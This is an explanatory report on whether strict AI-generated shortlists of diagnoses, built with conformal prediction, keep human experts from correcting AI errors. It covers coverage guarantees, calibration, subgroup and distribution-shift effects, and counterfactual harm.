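# Do AI-selected shortlists stop human overseers from catching AI errors?

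## How AI shortlists work and what critics fear

Decision-support systems are computer programs that help a professional choose among possible answers, such as which disease a patient has or which category a document belongs in. Many suggest a single answer, which the professional accepts or rejects. A newer kind uses AI to select a shortlist of possible answers, which researchers call a prediction set. Some designs require the professional to choose from the shortlist, and critics object that this stops the professional from catching the AI's mistakes.

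*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the running example of a doctor who sees patients remotely and has to diagnose a skin condition from a photograph. Suppose the software can recognise several hundred conditions and shortlists eczema, psoriasis and ringworm. The patient has an early lymphoma of the skin, which can look like any of the three, and the doctor suspects this because of something the patient mentioned on the call. If her screen lets her choose only from the shortlist, she cannot record her suspicion. She picks the condition that seems least wrong, and the file now shows that she diagnosed psoriasis.

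To build the list, a classifier (a model trained to sort items into categories) gives every possible answer a score between 0 and 1. The system lists the top answer and every other answer whose score reaches a cut-off. If eczema scores 0.50, psoriasis 0.25, ringworm 0.12 and lymphoma 0.04, a cut-off of 0.10 produces the doctor's three options. A low enough cut-off would have added lymphoma and other unlikely conditions. The list's length varies because a clear photograph may leave one answer above the cut-off, while a blurred one may leave eight.

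Coverage is the share of cases in which the shortlist contains the right answer. Designers usually set it with conformal prediction, which uses past cases with known answers (the calibration set) to build shortlists with the chosen coverage. The method assumes exchangeability, meaning new cases and calibration cases could be shuffled together without changing their statistics. Coverage is an average over many cases, and Hullman and colleagues stress that 95% coverage does not guarantee anything about the particular list a doctor sees.

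Experts must choose from a strict shortlist, but with a lenient one they are encouraged to use the list and may still give another answer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) built both kinds for an image-labelling experiment in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. The strict version showed only the shortlisted labels, and the lenient version added an "Other" option that let participants pick any remaining label.

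In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) point to a Google tool that offers shortlists of possible diagnoses based on skin images and patient history. They also cite a study in which the tool improved the diagnoses of physicians and nurses in one of every eight to ten cases. That result concerns accuracy and does not show how often users recovered a diagnosis that the tool had left out.

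### Three steps in catching an error

Human oversight means that a person examines what an automated system proposes and has the power to change the outcome. Putting a person in the process does not guarantee it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) gives the example of the risk assessment that Virginia uses in sentencing people for nonviolent felonies. A human decided every case, yet no rule required anyone to record or check the reasoning. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) raises a related worry that agendas and inspection records can create an appearance of control whether or not anyone exercises it. In both examples the human could have intervened and perhaps did not, whereas a strict shortlist may leave a human who wants to intervene with no way to do it.

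Catching an error can be split into three steps: noticing that something is wrong, entering the right answer for the case at hand, and getting the system corrected so that the same error doesn't affect the next patient.

If the right answer is missing from a strict shortlist, even a skilled expert cannot enter it. The designers, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, write that in such a case "we know that the expert's prediction will be incorrect". The result is an out-of-list error, a wrong decision made because the right answer was not on the shortlist.

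People can still notice an error that a shortlist prevents them from correcting, as a later system from the same research group illustrates. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) had people play a game in which they fight a wildfire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each turn, the player puts out one burning tile, and the software fades the burning tiles that the player may not select. A player can see a fire and judge it to be the most urgent, but be unable to put it out.

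The shortlist doesn't show diagnoses that the software leaves out, so whether a doctor notices a gap depends partly on how she works. Hullman and colleagues describe two habits that people reported in an image-labelling study. Some formed their own judgement, then checked whether it was on the list. Others read the list first and used it to limit what they considered. A doctor who judges first will see that her diagnosis is missing, while one who starts from the list may never think of lymphoma.

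Even then, her doubt has no effect unless she can report "none of these". If she has a button for that, a colleague can take over the case and the developers can count how often their lists miss the right answer. Without one, her forced choice is recorded just like a free one, and anyone who later trains a model on those records will take it for an expert's diagnosis. Developers may still learn the right answer another way, such as from a biopsy. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's method for tuning lists during use assumes that the true answers eventually arrive, but they acknowledge that in some settings these may be available only in the design phase.

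A "none of these" button lets the doctor stop the case and alert someone, but the shortlist is still strict because she cannot enter a diagnosis that isn't on it, such as lymphoma.

### An example with 10,000 cases

The following figures are illustrative. Two are close to the results of Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's image-labelling experiment, in which the classifier was right in 84.8% of cases and people without help were right in 76.0%.

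Suppose there are 10,000 cases. The AI's top answer is right in 85% of them, the expert alone is right in 76%, and the shortlist, which always includes the AI's top answer, contains the right answer in 95%. The AI's top answer is therefore wrong in 1,500 cases. The right answer is lower on the list in 1,000 of these and missing in the other 500.

| Cases | AI's top answer | Right answer on the list? | Can the expert enter it on a strict shortlist? | On a lenient shortlist? |
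|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,500 | Right | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1,000 | Wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 500 | Wrong | No | No | Yes |

The expert can correct the AI in the 1,000 cases, but she will not do so every time. She may also reject the AI's top answer in some of the 8,500 cases where it was right. So with this strict shortlist she can get at most 9,500 cases right, compared with 7,600 when she works alone.

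The restriction also does not necessarily prevent 500 correct decisions. If the doctor would have missed the lymphoma anyway, the list has not harmed the patient. The relevant quantity is counterfactual harm, the share of cases that an expert gets right alone but would get wrong with the shortlist. The figures above do not determine it, because the expert alone might have got all of the 500 right, or none.

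How bad 500 uncorrectable errors are depends on the alternative. An AI that acts on its top answer without a human check leaves all 1,500 errors in place. An expert who can give any answer could correct any of them, though she may make many errors of her own. In a design between these two, described in *From Debate to Decision* (2026), several AI models debate a question. The system acts alone if its list has shrunk to one answer and passes the list to a human if several remain. A one-item list can still be wrong, because the coverage guarantee is an average over lists of every length. Under a strict shortlist, the human does see such a case but can only choose the one listed answer.

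### The objection

In its strongest form the objection consists of two claims, one about errors and one about blame.

Critics claim that a strict shortlist prevents the human overseer from catching errors that leave the right answer off the list, and that these are the errors where her help is worth most. An answer is left off because the AI gave it a low score. If that answer is the right one, the AI has made a worse mistake than putting two good candidates in the wrong order. The overseer can therefore still correct the AI when it was nearly right, but not when it was badly wrong.

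The usual reasons for involving a human make this worse. Experts may know things that the model does not, such as a patient's attitude or a defendant's remorse, and Hullman and colleagues add that organisations often keep humans involved because they can adapt when the cases change. Straitouri and colleagues, who design such systems, also assume in their 2025 paper on the wildfire game that the human sees the full situation while the software may receive only a reduced version of it. Their example is a doctor who has talked with patients. If what the patient said on the call points to a diagnosis off the list, the doctor cannot choose it.

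This claim is logically true of any strict shortlist with coverage below 100%. How much it matters in practice depends on how often the expert would have picked the right answer when the shortlist omitted it, which is an empirical question.

Critics also argue that blame moves to a person who had no way to avoid the error. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this pattern its best-known name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system and so protect the technology's reputation. One of the paper's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator for the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, so operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they shut off pumps that they should have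 left running. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) apply the argument to medicine in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*. They argue that a clinician can end up absorbing legal liability for AI recommendations over which she has limited control, as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat. Some physicians already expect this. "I think, ultimately, it's still going to be the doctor", said one psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*. Blame also affects whether the system gets corrected because, according to *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, software companies have no incentive to make their products work better than profit requires if only the clinician is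 blamed.

None of these works examines strict shortlists. Lawton and colleagues argue that an arrangement is unfair to the clinician even when she can discard the AI's recommendation and decide for herself. A strict shortlist removes that option, so their argument should apply more strongly, provided that patients, employers and courts still treat her as the one who decided. A hospital could instead impose a strict shortlist and accept responsibility for every out-of-list error. That would protect the doctor from blame, but the patient with lymphoma would still leave with the wrong diagnosis.

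### Why designers restrict the expert

Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed the strict shortlist in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*. They treat the chance that the right answer is missing from the list as the rate at which their system will mislead experts. They accept that rate because of a weakness in ordinary decision support, where an expert receives a single suggestion and has to judge in each case whether to trust it. An AI's accuracy varies from case to case, and researchers had tried confidence scores and explanations without finding a dependable way to prevent misplaced trust. Experts who misjudge may do worse than they would have done with no AI at all. The system therefore "forcefully asks" the expert to choose from the list, so that good performance no longer depends on her knowing when to trust the AI.

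Requiring experts to choose from the list also lets designers control a trade-off by changing the list's length. A longer list omits the right answer less often but leaves experts a harder choice. If experts may choose answers outside the list, designers lose this control, and performance depends, according to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), on the expert "developing a good understanding" of when to choose from it.

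The 10,000 cases show why this is a serious argument. With a lenient shortlist, an expert who chooses an answer outside it can gain only in the 500 cases where the right answer is missing, and only if she then finds it. In the other 9,500 cases, going outside the list always makes her wrong. Nothing on the screen tells her which one list in twenty is defective, so she has to sense it, and the designers doubt that people can do this well enough. A later experiment supports their doubt, since participants with strict shortlists were more accurate than participants with lenient ones. The 2022 paper had no such evidence. Its experts were simulated, and in the tests on real images Straitouri and colleagues based them on answers that people had given without any list.

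In a footnote, they defend the restriction by saying that many systems experts use every day limit their choices in normal operation, and they give the example of a pilot flying a plane. Modern airliners have software that blocks commands that would take the aircraft beyond its structural or aerodynamic limits. The comparison holds insofar as both systems overrule a trained professional to get better results on average. It is weaker because flight protection blocks manoeuvres that engineers know are dangerous to the airframe, while a shortlist blocks answers that a classifier scored low, and in the shortlist example one of those answers is correct in 5% of cases.

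In the same footnote, they concede that the restriction does not mean the expert should be unable to "essentially switch off the system" in "extreme circumstances". They do not define extreme circumstances, and their mathematical model does not include this option, since it gives every answer outside the list a probability of zero. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez repeat the pilot comparison in the next paper, but their footnote there omits the sentence about switching off the system.

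An off switch would let the doctor enter her own diagnosis. But to use it well she has to recognise when the AI has failed, and the strict shortlist is designed so that results do not depend on that judgement. If she may use the switch whenever she disagrees, the shortlist is lenient in practice, while a switch reserved for emergencies will not help with a non-urgent case such as a rash that looks like psoriasis.

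The designers do lift the restriction in one situation that calls for no such judgement. Conformal prediction can occasionally produce an empty list, and in their experiment Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez then let participants choose from all the labels. This exception covers only failures that the software can detect by itself, so it would not have applied to the doctor's list, which had three plausible conditions on it.

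## What the mathematics guarantees about missing answers

Designers of strict shortlists can respond to the objection with a theorem. If they build the lists by conformal prediction, they can choose in advance how often the right answer will be missing, however good or bad the AI is. The proof is sound and short, but it is an open question how much of the objection it answers.

### Building a list with 95% coverage

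*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual method. Developers start with a trained classifier and a calibration set that they did not use in training. Suppose the calibration set is a clinic's 120 past photographs with confirmed diagnoses. For each photograph, the developers subtract the AI's score for the correct diagnosis from 1. The result is called a conformal score, or "misfit" in this report. If the AI gave the correct diagnosis 0.70, the misfit is 0.30. A misfit close to 1 means that the AI was badly wrong.

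Next the developers sort the 120 misfits from smallest to largest and pick one as the limit. For 95% coverage they pick the 115th, which is 95% of 121, rounded up. Using 121 instead of 120 is a slight correction that moves the limit up one place from the 114th. Suppose the 115th misfit is 0.90. For a new patient, the software lists every condition whose misfit would be at most 0.90, which means every condition the AI scored at 0.10 or higher. The doctor's list uses this cut-off, so it leaves out lymphoma, which has a misfit of 0.96.

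The proof depends on how the new patient's misfit ranks among the other 120. Nobody can calculate the new misfit before the diagnosis is known, but under exchangeability it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 121. The right diagnosis is on the list whenever the new misfit is among the 115 smallest, which has a chance of 115 in 121, or 95.04%. With the uncorrected limit, the chance would be 114 in 121, or 94.2%, just short of the target. In general, if no two misfits are equal, coverage with n calibration cases is at least the target and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1).

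This argument doesn't depend on the AI's skill. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were random noise, the lists would be random samples of the possible answers, but still large enough to reach the coverage target. With 400 skin conditions, every list would contain about 380 of them. A better AI gives shorter lists at the same coverage.

### How far one calibration set can stray

The 95% is an average over new patients and over all the calibration sets the clinic might have collected, but the clinic has only one. If its 120 cases happened to be easy, the limit is too tight, and the lists will be too short for as long as the clinic uses that limit.

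Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) derive the size of this effect in their forthcoming textbook, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. They assume that the cases are independent draws from one population, which is somewhat stronger than exchangeability. The true coverage that a calibration set produces then follows a Beta distribution with variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2), where α is the chosen miss rate. For α = 0.05 and n = 120, the variance is 0.0475/122, or about 0.0004, so the standard deviation is about two percentage points.

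If a calibration set is one standard deviation worse than average, coverage falls to 93%, and the correct answer is missing for 700 of 10,000 patients instead of 500. By the same distribution, about 44% of calibration sets of this size give a true coverage below 95%, about 7.5% give less than 92%, and 1.6% give less than 90%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) calls the cases well below target "bad calibration" and stresses that the standard guarantee controls only the mean of the distribution, not the lower tail, which determines how often a clinic gets a bad set.

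Halving the standard deviation of coverage takes four times as many cases. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which brings it down to 0.7 percentage points at a 95% target. A clinic that cannot get that many can set a higher limit. If it sets the limit at the 118th misfit instead of the 115th, the chance that true coverage is below 95% drops from 44% to under 6%. Average coverage rises to 97.5%, but the doctor has longer lists to read.

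Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez rely on this second kind of guarantee, which holds with high probability for the particular calibration set used. They need it because they compare many coverage levels and keep the one that works best, which can break the symmetry of ranks. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version of this problem as an exercise, in which a developer keeps whichever of two models has the lower error on the calibration set and then calibrates it on the same cases. The chosen model will tend to look better on those cases than on new patients, so a new patient is no longer interchangeable with the calibration cases and the usual guarantee no longer holds.

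### What a bound on frequency leaves open

With a strict list, the miss rate equals the rate of out-of-list errors, so a bound on one also bounds the other. The defenders' reply succeeds to that extent. A hospital that follows the recipe on a stable population can expect roughly 500 such errors in 10,000 cases, and few other forms of decision support provide such an estimate. The hospital can reduce the number of these errors by using longer lists.

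However, the theorem does not identify the 500 cases. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) mentions a "cheating" strategy that shows every possible answer in a fixed share of cases and an empty list in the rest. With the share set at 95%, its coverage is 95%. The strategy would not help a doctor make a diagnosis, but the doctor would spot every miss at once because the list would be blank. A conformal list is far more useful, but its misses look just like its hits. Both procedures have the same coverage, so coverage does not indicate whether an overseer can notice an error.

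The length of a list gives the doctor a partial hint about how hard the case is. A good procedure produces longer lists for harder cases, but Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the coverage guarantee does not imply this and that developers have to check it separately. Very short lists can be the most misleading. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 lists have a single item and contain the right answer 93% of the time, while the other 4,000 are longer and contain it 98% of the time, for an average of 95%. A reader commenting on Jessica Hullman's blog post *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* worried that people will assume one-item lists are right at least as often as the target, when they may be right much less often.

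The average can also hide differences between groups of patients. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 patients have common conditions and 1,000 have rare ones. If coverage is 98% for the common conditions and 68% for the rare ones, the lists contain the right answer in 8,820 plus 680 cases, or 9,500, which meets the 95% target. Of the 500 misses, 320 are patients with rare conditions. A patient with a rare condition is therefore sixteen times as likely as one with a common condition to have a condition that the doctor cannot enter. Angelopoulos and Bates give an extreme case in which coverage is 90% because the lists always contain the right answer for 90% of people and never for the other 10%. They also report that the simple recipe tends to give hard subgroups too little coverage and easy ones too much, so the misses are likely to be concentrated in the cases where the AI performs poorly.

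Developers can address this by calibrating separately for each group they can recognise in advance, such as age bands. They can also calibrate by diagnosis, giving lymphoma its own limit based only on past lymphomas, so that lists contain lymphoma for 95% of the patients who have it. This requires enough confirmed cases of each disease. With fewer than 19 lymphomas in the calibration set, no finite limit can guarantee 95%, and the method has to put lymphoma on every list. A clinic might accept or even want that for one dangerous disease, but doing the same for a hundred rare conditions would add a hundred diagnoses to every list.

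Doctors would most like a guarantee for the patient in front of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can provide one for every possible population unless its lists are useless. Since no two patients are exactly alike, past cases cannot rule out that a tiny fraction of the population consists of exact doubles of a given patient who all have some far-fetched condition. The guarantee must hold for those doubles too, so the method has to list that condition for the patient at least 95% of the time. The same reasoning applies to every other condition, however far-fetched.

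Some medical writing overlooks this limit. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman cites a *Nature Medicine* commentary that presents conformal prediction as a source of "personalized measures of uncertainty". She is equally critical of sceptics who dismiss the whole approach because of the limits of its simplest version, even though other versions offer guarantees for groups and for diagnoses. Her complaint is fair, and a critic who points to the 68% should also say whether the clinic could have calibrated rare conditions separately.

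### When the patients change

All of this assumes that new patients resemble the calibration cases. Suppose the clinic opens its service to a region where 30% of patients have rare conditions instead of 10%, while coverage within each group stays the same. Out of 10,000 cases, the lists then contain the right answer for 6,860 patients with common conditions and 2,040 with rare ones, so coverage is 89%. Missing answers rise from 500 to 1,100 with no change to the software. Calibrating each group separately would have prevented this drop, because if every group has 95% coverage, so does any mixture of them. It would not protect against a change within a group, such as a new phone camera that makes every photograph redder. A disease that the classifier was never built to recognise cannot appear on any list, whatever the limit.

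Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher cited in Hullman's blog post on when prediction sets help, argues that the decisions people want to base on such lists often change the population that comes next, which breaks exchangeability. Exchangeability also fails if the AI behaves differently in use than it did during calibration.

The misfit measures how badly an answer agrees with what the AI has learned. An AI that is confidently wrong about an unfamiliar rash will produce a short list, so overseers can't rely on a long list to warn them that a patient is unfamiliar. Hullman has found medical papers that describe the misfit as a measure of how strange a new patient is, and she counts this among the misinterpretations.

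Hullman and colleagues briefly survey two kinds of statistical repair. One gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new population, which works if the developers know how the population has changed. Hullman warns in her post on misinterpretations that no "knowledge-free" version exists, since someone always has to specify which changes the lists should withstand. One of her readers, who predicts the size of health-insurance claims, expected Covid to ruin the coverage but found that it did not. That anecdote is about sums of money rather than diagnoses, but it shows that a broken assumption doesn't always do much damage.

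The other repair adjusts the lists during use. The software lengthens its lists after every miss and shortens them slightly after every hit. For a 5% miss rate, the step after a miss is 19 times the step after a hit, so the two balance when one case in twenty is a miss. Yang, Kim and Park (2026) explain in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* that methods of this family guarantee the target coverage in the long run with no assumption about the data, even if an adversary picks the cases.

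So adaptive methods would bring the clinic back from 89% to 95%, but only as a long-run average. The correction comes too late for patients whose diagnoses were missing while the software was adjusting. And because the adjustment lengthens everyone's list, patients with rare conditions may still fare much worse than the rest.

### The feedback trap

The software must detect a miss before it can lengthen the lists in response. Most adaptive methods assume that the software receives the right answer after every case. In a clinic with a strict shortlist, the most convenient source of right answers is the doctor's own choice, which always comes from the list. If the clinic records that choice as the true diagnosis, the software will detect no misses and will measure coverage at 100%, whether real coverage is 95% or has fallen to 89%.

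The error then grows. An adaptive method fed with these records receives only hits, so it keeps shortening the lists. Ordinary recalibration has the same effect, because every recorded answer passed the old cut-off, and a new one that keeps only 95% of them must be stricter. Suppose the records contain only the cases in which the right answer was listed, and the developers recalibrate on those. Real coverage falls from 95% to 95% of 95%, which is 90.25%, and then to about 86% in the next round, while the dashboard shows 100% throughout. In the running example, the AI's top answer alone achieves almost the same coverage, 85%.

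Ge and colleagues study a slightly milder situation, in which the system learns the right answer if it was on the list and otherwise learns only that it was missing. In their main example, document search, a user can point out the right document among those shown or report that the search failed, but cannot name a document the system never displayed. They describe the same loop, in which ignoring the misses makes developers' estimates worse, and worse estimates make further misses more likely.

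They tested this on image classification, document search and setting reserve prices in auctions, with 10,000 rounds each and a coverage target of 90%. A standard adaptive method, which updated its estimate of the scores only when the right answer was on the list, fell short of the target in all three tasks. So did a naive method that used its running estimate at every step without allowing for error. The new algorithm reached the target. It starts by listing every option and shortens the lists only as far as a cautious estimate allows. It records each miss as a case just beyond the current cut-off. Its guarantee assumes a stable population, an assumption that Yang and colleagues drop.

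Both algorithms need a report that the right answer was missing. *Efficient Online Set-valued Classification with Bandit Feedback* (Wang and Qiao, 2024) describes a method that uses less information, only whether one chosen answer was right. A clinic would have this kind of feedback if a patient's psoriasis treatment failed and it learned that she did not have psoriasis, but not what she did have. The clinic learns even less when it records a forced choice as the correct diagnosis.

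A "none of these" button records a missing answer only when the doctor notices that it's missing. Suppose she presses it in 200 of the 500 cases where the right answer is missing, and picks a listed condition in the other 300. Measured coverage would then be 98%, while actual coverage is 95%. The clinic would need another way to confirm diagnoses, at least for a sample of patients, to find the other 300.

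A hospital knows from the theorem what coverage to expect if the assumption holds, but it needs correct answers from outside the system to check whether the assumption still holds. Without them, a strict list removes the evidence that its guarantee has failed.

### When designers aim at accuracy

So far we have treated coverage as a safety level that somebody sets, but research on strict shortlists often uses it differently. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, for example, look for the coverage at which experts make the most correct decisions on average, and they accept whatever miss rate comes with it.

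Illustrative figures show how this works. Assume that experts pick the right answer 84% of the time when it is on a long list, 90% when it is on a medium one and 97% when it is on a short one. In 10,000 cases, a strict system then produces these errors:

| Coverage | Right answer missing | Right answer listed, expert chooses another | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 1,584 | 1,684 |
| 95% | 500 | 950 | 1,450 |
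| 90% | 1,000 | 270 | 1,270 |

A designer who wants the most accurate decisions will choose 90%. This is reasonable if all errors are equally harmful, since 180 more patients get the right diagnosis than at 95%. But it also doubles the number of errors that no expert could have corrected to 1,000, even though nobody decided that this many were acceptable.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* drops the rule that a list must consist of the AI's highest-scoring answers. Its main example has three possible answers with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The expert never confuses the second answer with the third, but when either of them is right she picks the first 40% of the time. If she chooses among all three, she is right in 49% of cases. If the list leaves out the first answer, she is right in 60%, because she can easily tell the other two apart. The best list therefore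 omits the most likely answer. Its coverage is 60%, and the expert gets every case wrong where the first answer is true, including the one in three that she would have got right unaided.

Finding the best list is computationally intractable in general. De Toni and his colleagues therefore propose a greedy algorithm, which adds answers one at a time according to how much each would raise the expert's estimated accuracy. This estimate requires a table of how often the expert mistakes each answer for every other answer. In simulations with fairly noisy photographs, the expert's accuracy was 92.5% with the greedy lists, 91.9% with the best conformal lists and 77.1% without help. The algorithm had access to the exact model that generated the simulated experts' choices, so gains with real experts may be smaller. The paper also reports that coverage may be a bad proxy for experts' accuracy.

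This design changes what an overseer can infer from a missing answer. An answer is missing from a conformal list because the AI scored it low. With an accuracy-maximising list, the software may have dropped even the answer the AI ranked first, because that answer tends to distract the expert. A doctor can't tell whether a missing diagnosis scored low or was dropped as a distraction, and she might be surprised to find the obvious one gone.

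Designers could choose other aims. Hullman and colleagues suggest first requiring decisions of a certain quality, then maximising coverage within that requirement. A clinic could also reverse the order, fixing a minimum coverage for each dangerous disease and then seeking accuracy among the lists that meet it. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), the human and the AI build the list together, and avoiding counterfactual harm is one of the method's two founding principles. With any of these approaches, someone would have chosen how many answers could be missing, or how much harm they could do, and could defend that choice.

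### What a doctor can do with a coverage figure

Even if a hospital has chosen 95% coverage deliberately and has data showing that it holds, the doctor still has to turn a list into a decision. Hullman and colleagues argue that coverage alone does not determine how to do this. The doctor can weigh a calibrated probability (one that matches how often the event occurs) against the consequences of being wrong, but a list does not show which of its items are more credible.

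The paper describes several strategies a person might follow. For example, conditions A, B and C might occur in one half, one third and one sixth of patients, and a list might contain only B and C. A doctor who keeps B and C in their usual proportions and treats the 95% coverage as the probability that this particular list contains the right condition will put B at 63%, C at 32% and A at 5%. Another may treat B and C as equally likely. A cautious doctor may ignore the probabilities and choose the treatment that does least harm if the patient has the worse of the two conditions. These doctors may treat the patient differently even though they saw the same list with the same coverage.

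According to a recent result by Kiyani and co-authors, which Hullman and colleagues cite, the cautious colleague's rule is the best one for someone who knows only the list and its coverage and wants protection against bad outcomes in all but the chosen share of cases. That may be a sensible aim in medicine. But the rule considers only the conditions on the list, so it doesn't protect a patient whose lymphoma isn't listed.

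The argument for a strict list is weakest when the doctor knows something the software does not. A designer might favor such a list because it spares her the hardest part, deciding whether to look beyond it. But the developers calculated the 95% coverage from photographs. Suppose 2% of patients whose condition is on the list mention a patch that has not changed for years, and 20% of those whose condition is missing do. Among 10,000 patients, that is 190 whose condition is on the list and 100 whose condition is missing. When a patient makes the remark, the chance that the right answer is missing is 100 in 290, or about a third. Coverage across all patients is still 95%, but that figure is badly misleading for a doctor who has just heard the remark.

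Hullman and colleagues conclude that probabilities based only on the model's information should be expected to be wrong from the human's point of view whenever she may know more than the model. If she knows nothing the model doesn't, they add, full automation should give the best decisions, and an organisation may be keeping her for reasons of liability. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* makes a similar point in a footnote, which says one may doubt whether combining expert and model is a worthy goal if the expert has no extra information. The designers therefore involve an expert for her extra knowledge, which their coverage figure leaves out.

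## How many of the expert's correct answers a shortlist blocks

Coverage falls by the same amount for every case where the list omits the right answer, but a strict shortlist blocks a correction only where the expert would have given that answer on her own. Suppose that in the running example she would have known the right answer in 200 of the 500 cases where the list omits it. Working alone, she is right in 7,600 cases, so the list contains the right answer in the other 7,400. Suppose also that with the strict shortlist she picks the right answer in 90% of the 9,500 cases where the list contains it.

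| | Right answer listed | Right answer missing | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone, right | 7,400 | 200 | 7,600 |
| Expert alone, wrong | 2,100 | 300 | 2,400 |
| Expert with strict shortlist, right | 8,550 | 0 | 8,550 |
| Expert with strict shortlist, wrong | 950 | 500 | 1,450 |

The shortlist gains 1,150 correct answers in the first column and loses 200 in the second, for a net gain of 950. Defenders can accurately cite the net gain, and critics the 200 lost answers.

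The number of correct answers lost depends on whether the expert and the AI fail on the same cases. If their errors were unrelated, she would know 76% of the correct answers missing from the shortlists, or 380. She would know fewer if the photographs the AI gets wrong are also hard for people, and she might know more if she has heard something on the call that the software lacks. Two clinics with the same 95% coverage could therefore lose very different numbers of correct diagnoses.

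### A definition that nobody can observe directly

In their 2024 paper on counterfactual harm, Straitouri and colleagues define this loss formally. For a single case, let A be 1 if the expert is right without the list and 0 if she is wrong, and let L be 1 or 0 in the same way for the answer she would have given with the list. The harm in that case is the expected value of max(0, A − L). It can be above zero only if she is right without the list, and a correct answer gained in another case does not offset it. The system's counterfactual harm is the average over all cases.

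Straitouri and colleagues define harm by starting with what the expert does alone and considering what the list would have changed. Richens and co-authors had earlier defined it for a system already in use, by considering what the expert would have done without it. Straitouri and colleagues prefer their version because a hospital can estimate the harm before exposing any patient to the system.

We can observe an expert's first answer to a case with the shortlist or without it, but not both. A doctor who has diagnosed a patient alone cannot go back and diagnose the same patient for the first time with a list in front of her. A randomised trial does not solve this, because it compares groups. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) explains that a trial shows how often each outcome occurs under each treatment, but not which combination of outcomes the same person would have had under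 the different treatments.

In the running example, a perfect trial would show that experts are right in 76% of cases alone and 85.5% with the list. Given those two figures, the list could be causing harm in anywhere from 0% to 14.5% of cases. The harm is 0% if every expert who was right alone is also right with the list, and 14.5% if every error made with the list falls on a case that the expert would have got right alone.

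### One answer under a strong assumption, a range under a weaker one

To narrow this down, researchers have to assume something about how people use shortlists. An expert can lose her correct answer to a shortlist in two ways. If the list omits the answer, she is certain to lose it. If the list includes it, she may still switch to another item, as when a doctor who would have said eczema sees ringworm, which she had not considered, and changes her mind.

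The stronger assumption in the paper, counterfactual monotonicity, rules out temptation. It says that an expert who picks the right answer from a longer list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contains it, with everything else unchanged. Working alone is the same as choosing from the full list of conditions, so an expert who is right alone would also be right with any shortlist that contains the answer. The shortlist can then cause harm only by omitting the answer, and counterfactual harm equals the share of cases in which the expert is right alone and the shortlist omits the answer. In the running example, that is 200 cases in 10,000, or 2%.

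This result is convenient because it requires only three facts about each past case: the right answer, the list the software would have produced, and the expert's unaided judgement. But the assumption compares two choices by the same person in the same situation, so no experiment can test it. Straitouri and colleagues advise caution about relying on it in high-stakes settings.

They also offer a weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity. Among cases with the same features and the same right answer, experts must succeed at least as often with a shorter list that contains the answer as with a longer one. The shorter list may lead some doctors to choose ringworm instead of the right answer, provided that it helps at least as many others choose correctly. Researchers can test this assumption by giving different people lists of different lengths.

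The test used data from an experiment in which people chose labels for images from lists of varying length. There were too few judgements per image to test each image separately, so the researchers sorted images with the same label into four levels of difficulty. They also compared people who were better and worse at recognising each label. Accuracy was higher with shorter lists as long as the images were not too easy. That supports the assumption for groups of similar images, though a group average could still hide particular images on which a shorter list makes people less accurate.

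Under the weaker assumption, the data give only a range. The lower end is still 2%, because the expert cannot enter an answer that a strict shortlist omits. In the 9,500 cases where the right answer is listed, the number of correct answers she loses by using the list cannot exceed the number of errors she makes with it. By assumption, that is no more than the 2,100 errors she makes alone. Adding the 200 blocked answers gives an upper end of 2,300 cases, or 23%.

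A range from 2% to 23% is too wide to show whether the shortlist blocks few or many of the expert's correct answers. The upper bound is also higher for a list of every possible condition than for the strict shortlist, even though the full list restricts nothing and so causes no harm. The same formula gives the full list a bound of 24%, which is the expert's own error rate. In the experiments with one classifier, the bound was about 23% whatever the length of the list, so it cannot help a designer choose between lists.

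A clinic could tighten the upper bound by running a trial to count the errors that experts make with the list when the right answer is on it. Using that count, 950, in place of the 2,100 lowers the bound to 11.5%. The proof in the paper's appendix includes this tighter version as an intermediate step. But because it requires trial data, it can't be used to estimate harm before anyone uses the system.

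### Putting a cap on harm

If designers accept the stronger assumption, they can limit harm in much the same way as they limit missing answers. Straitouri and colleagues adapt conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and co-authors introduced to control errors other than plain misses. The calibration set must also include the expert's unaided diagnosis for each photograph.

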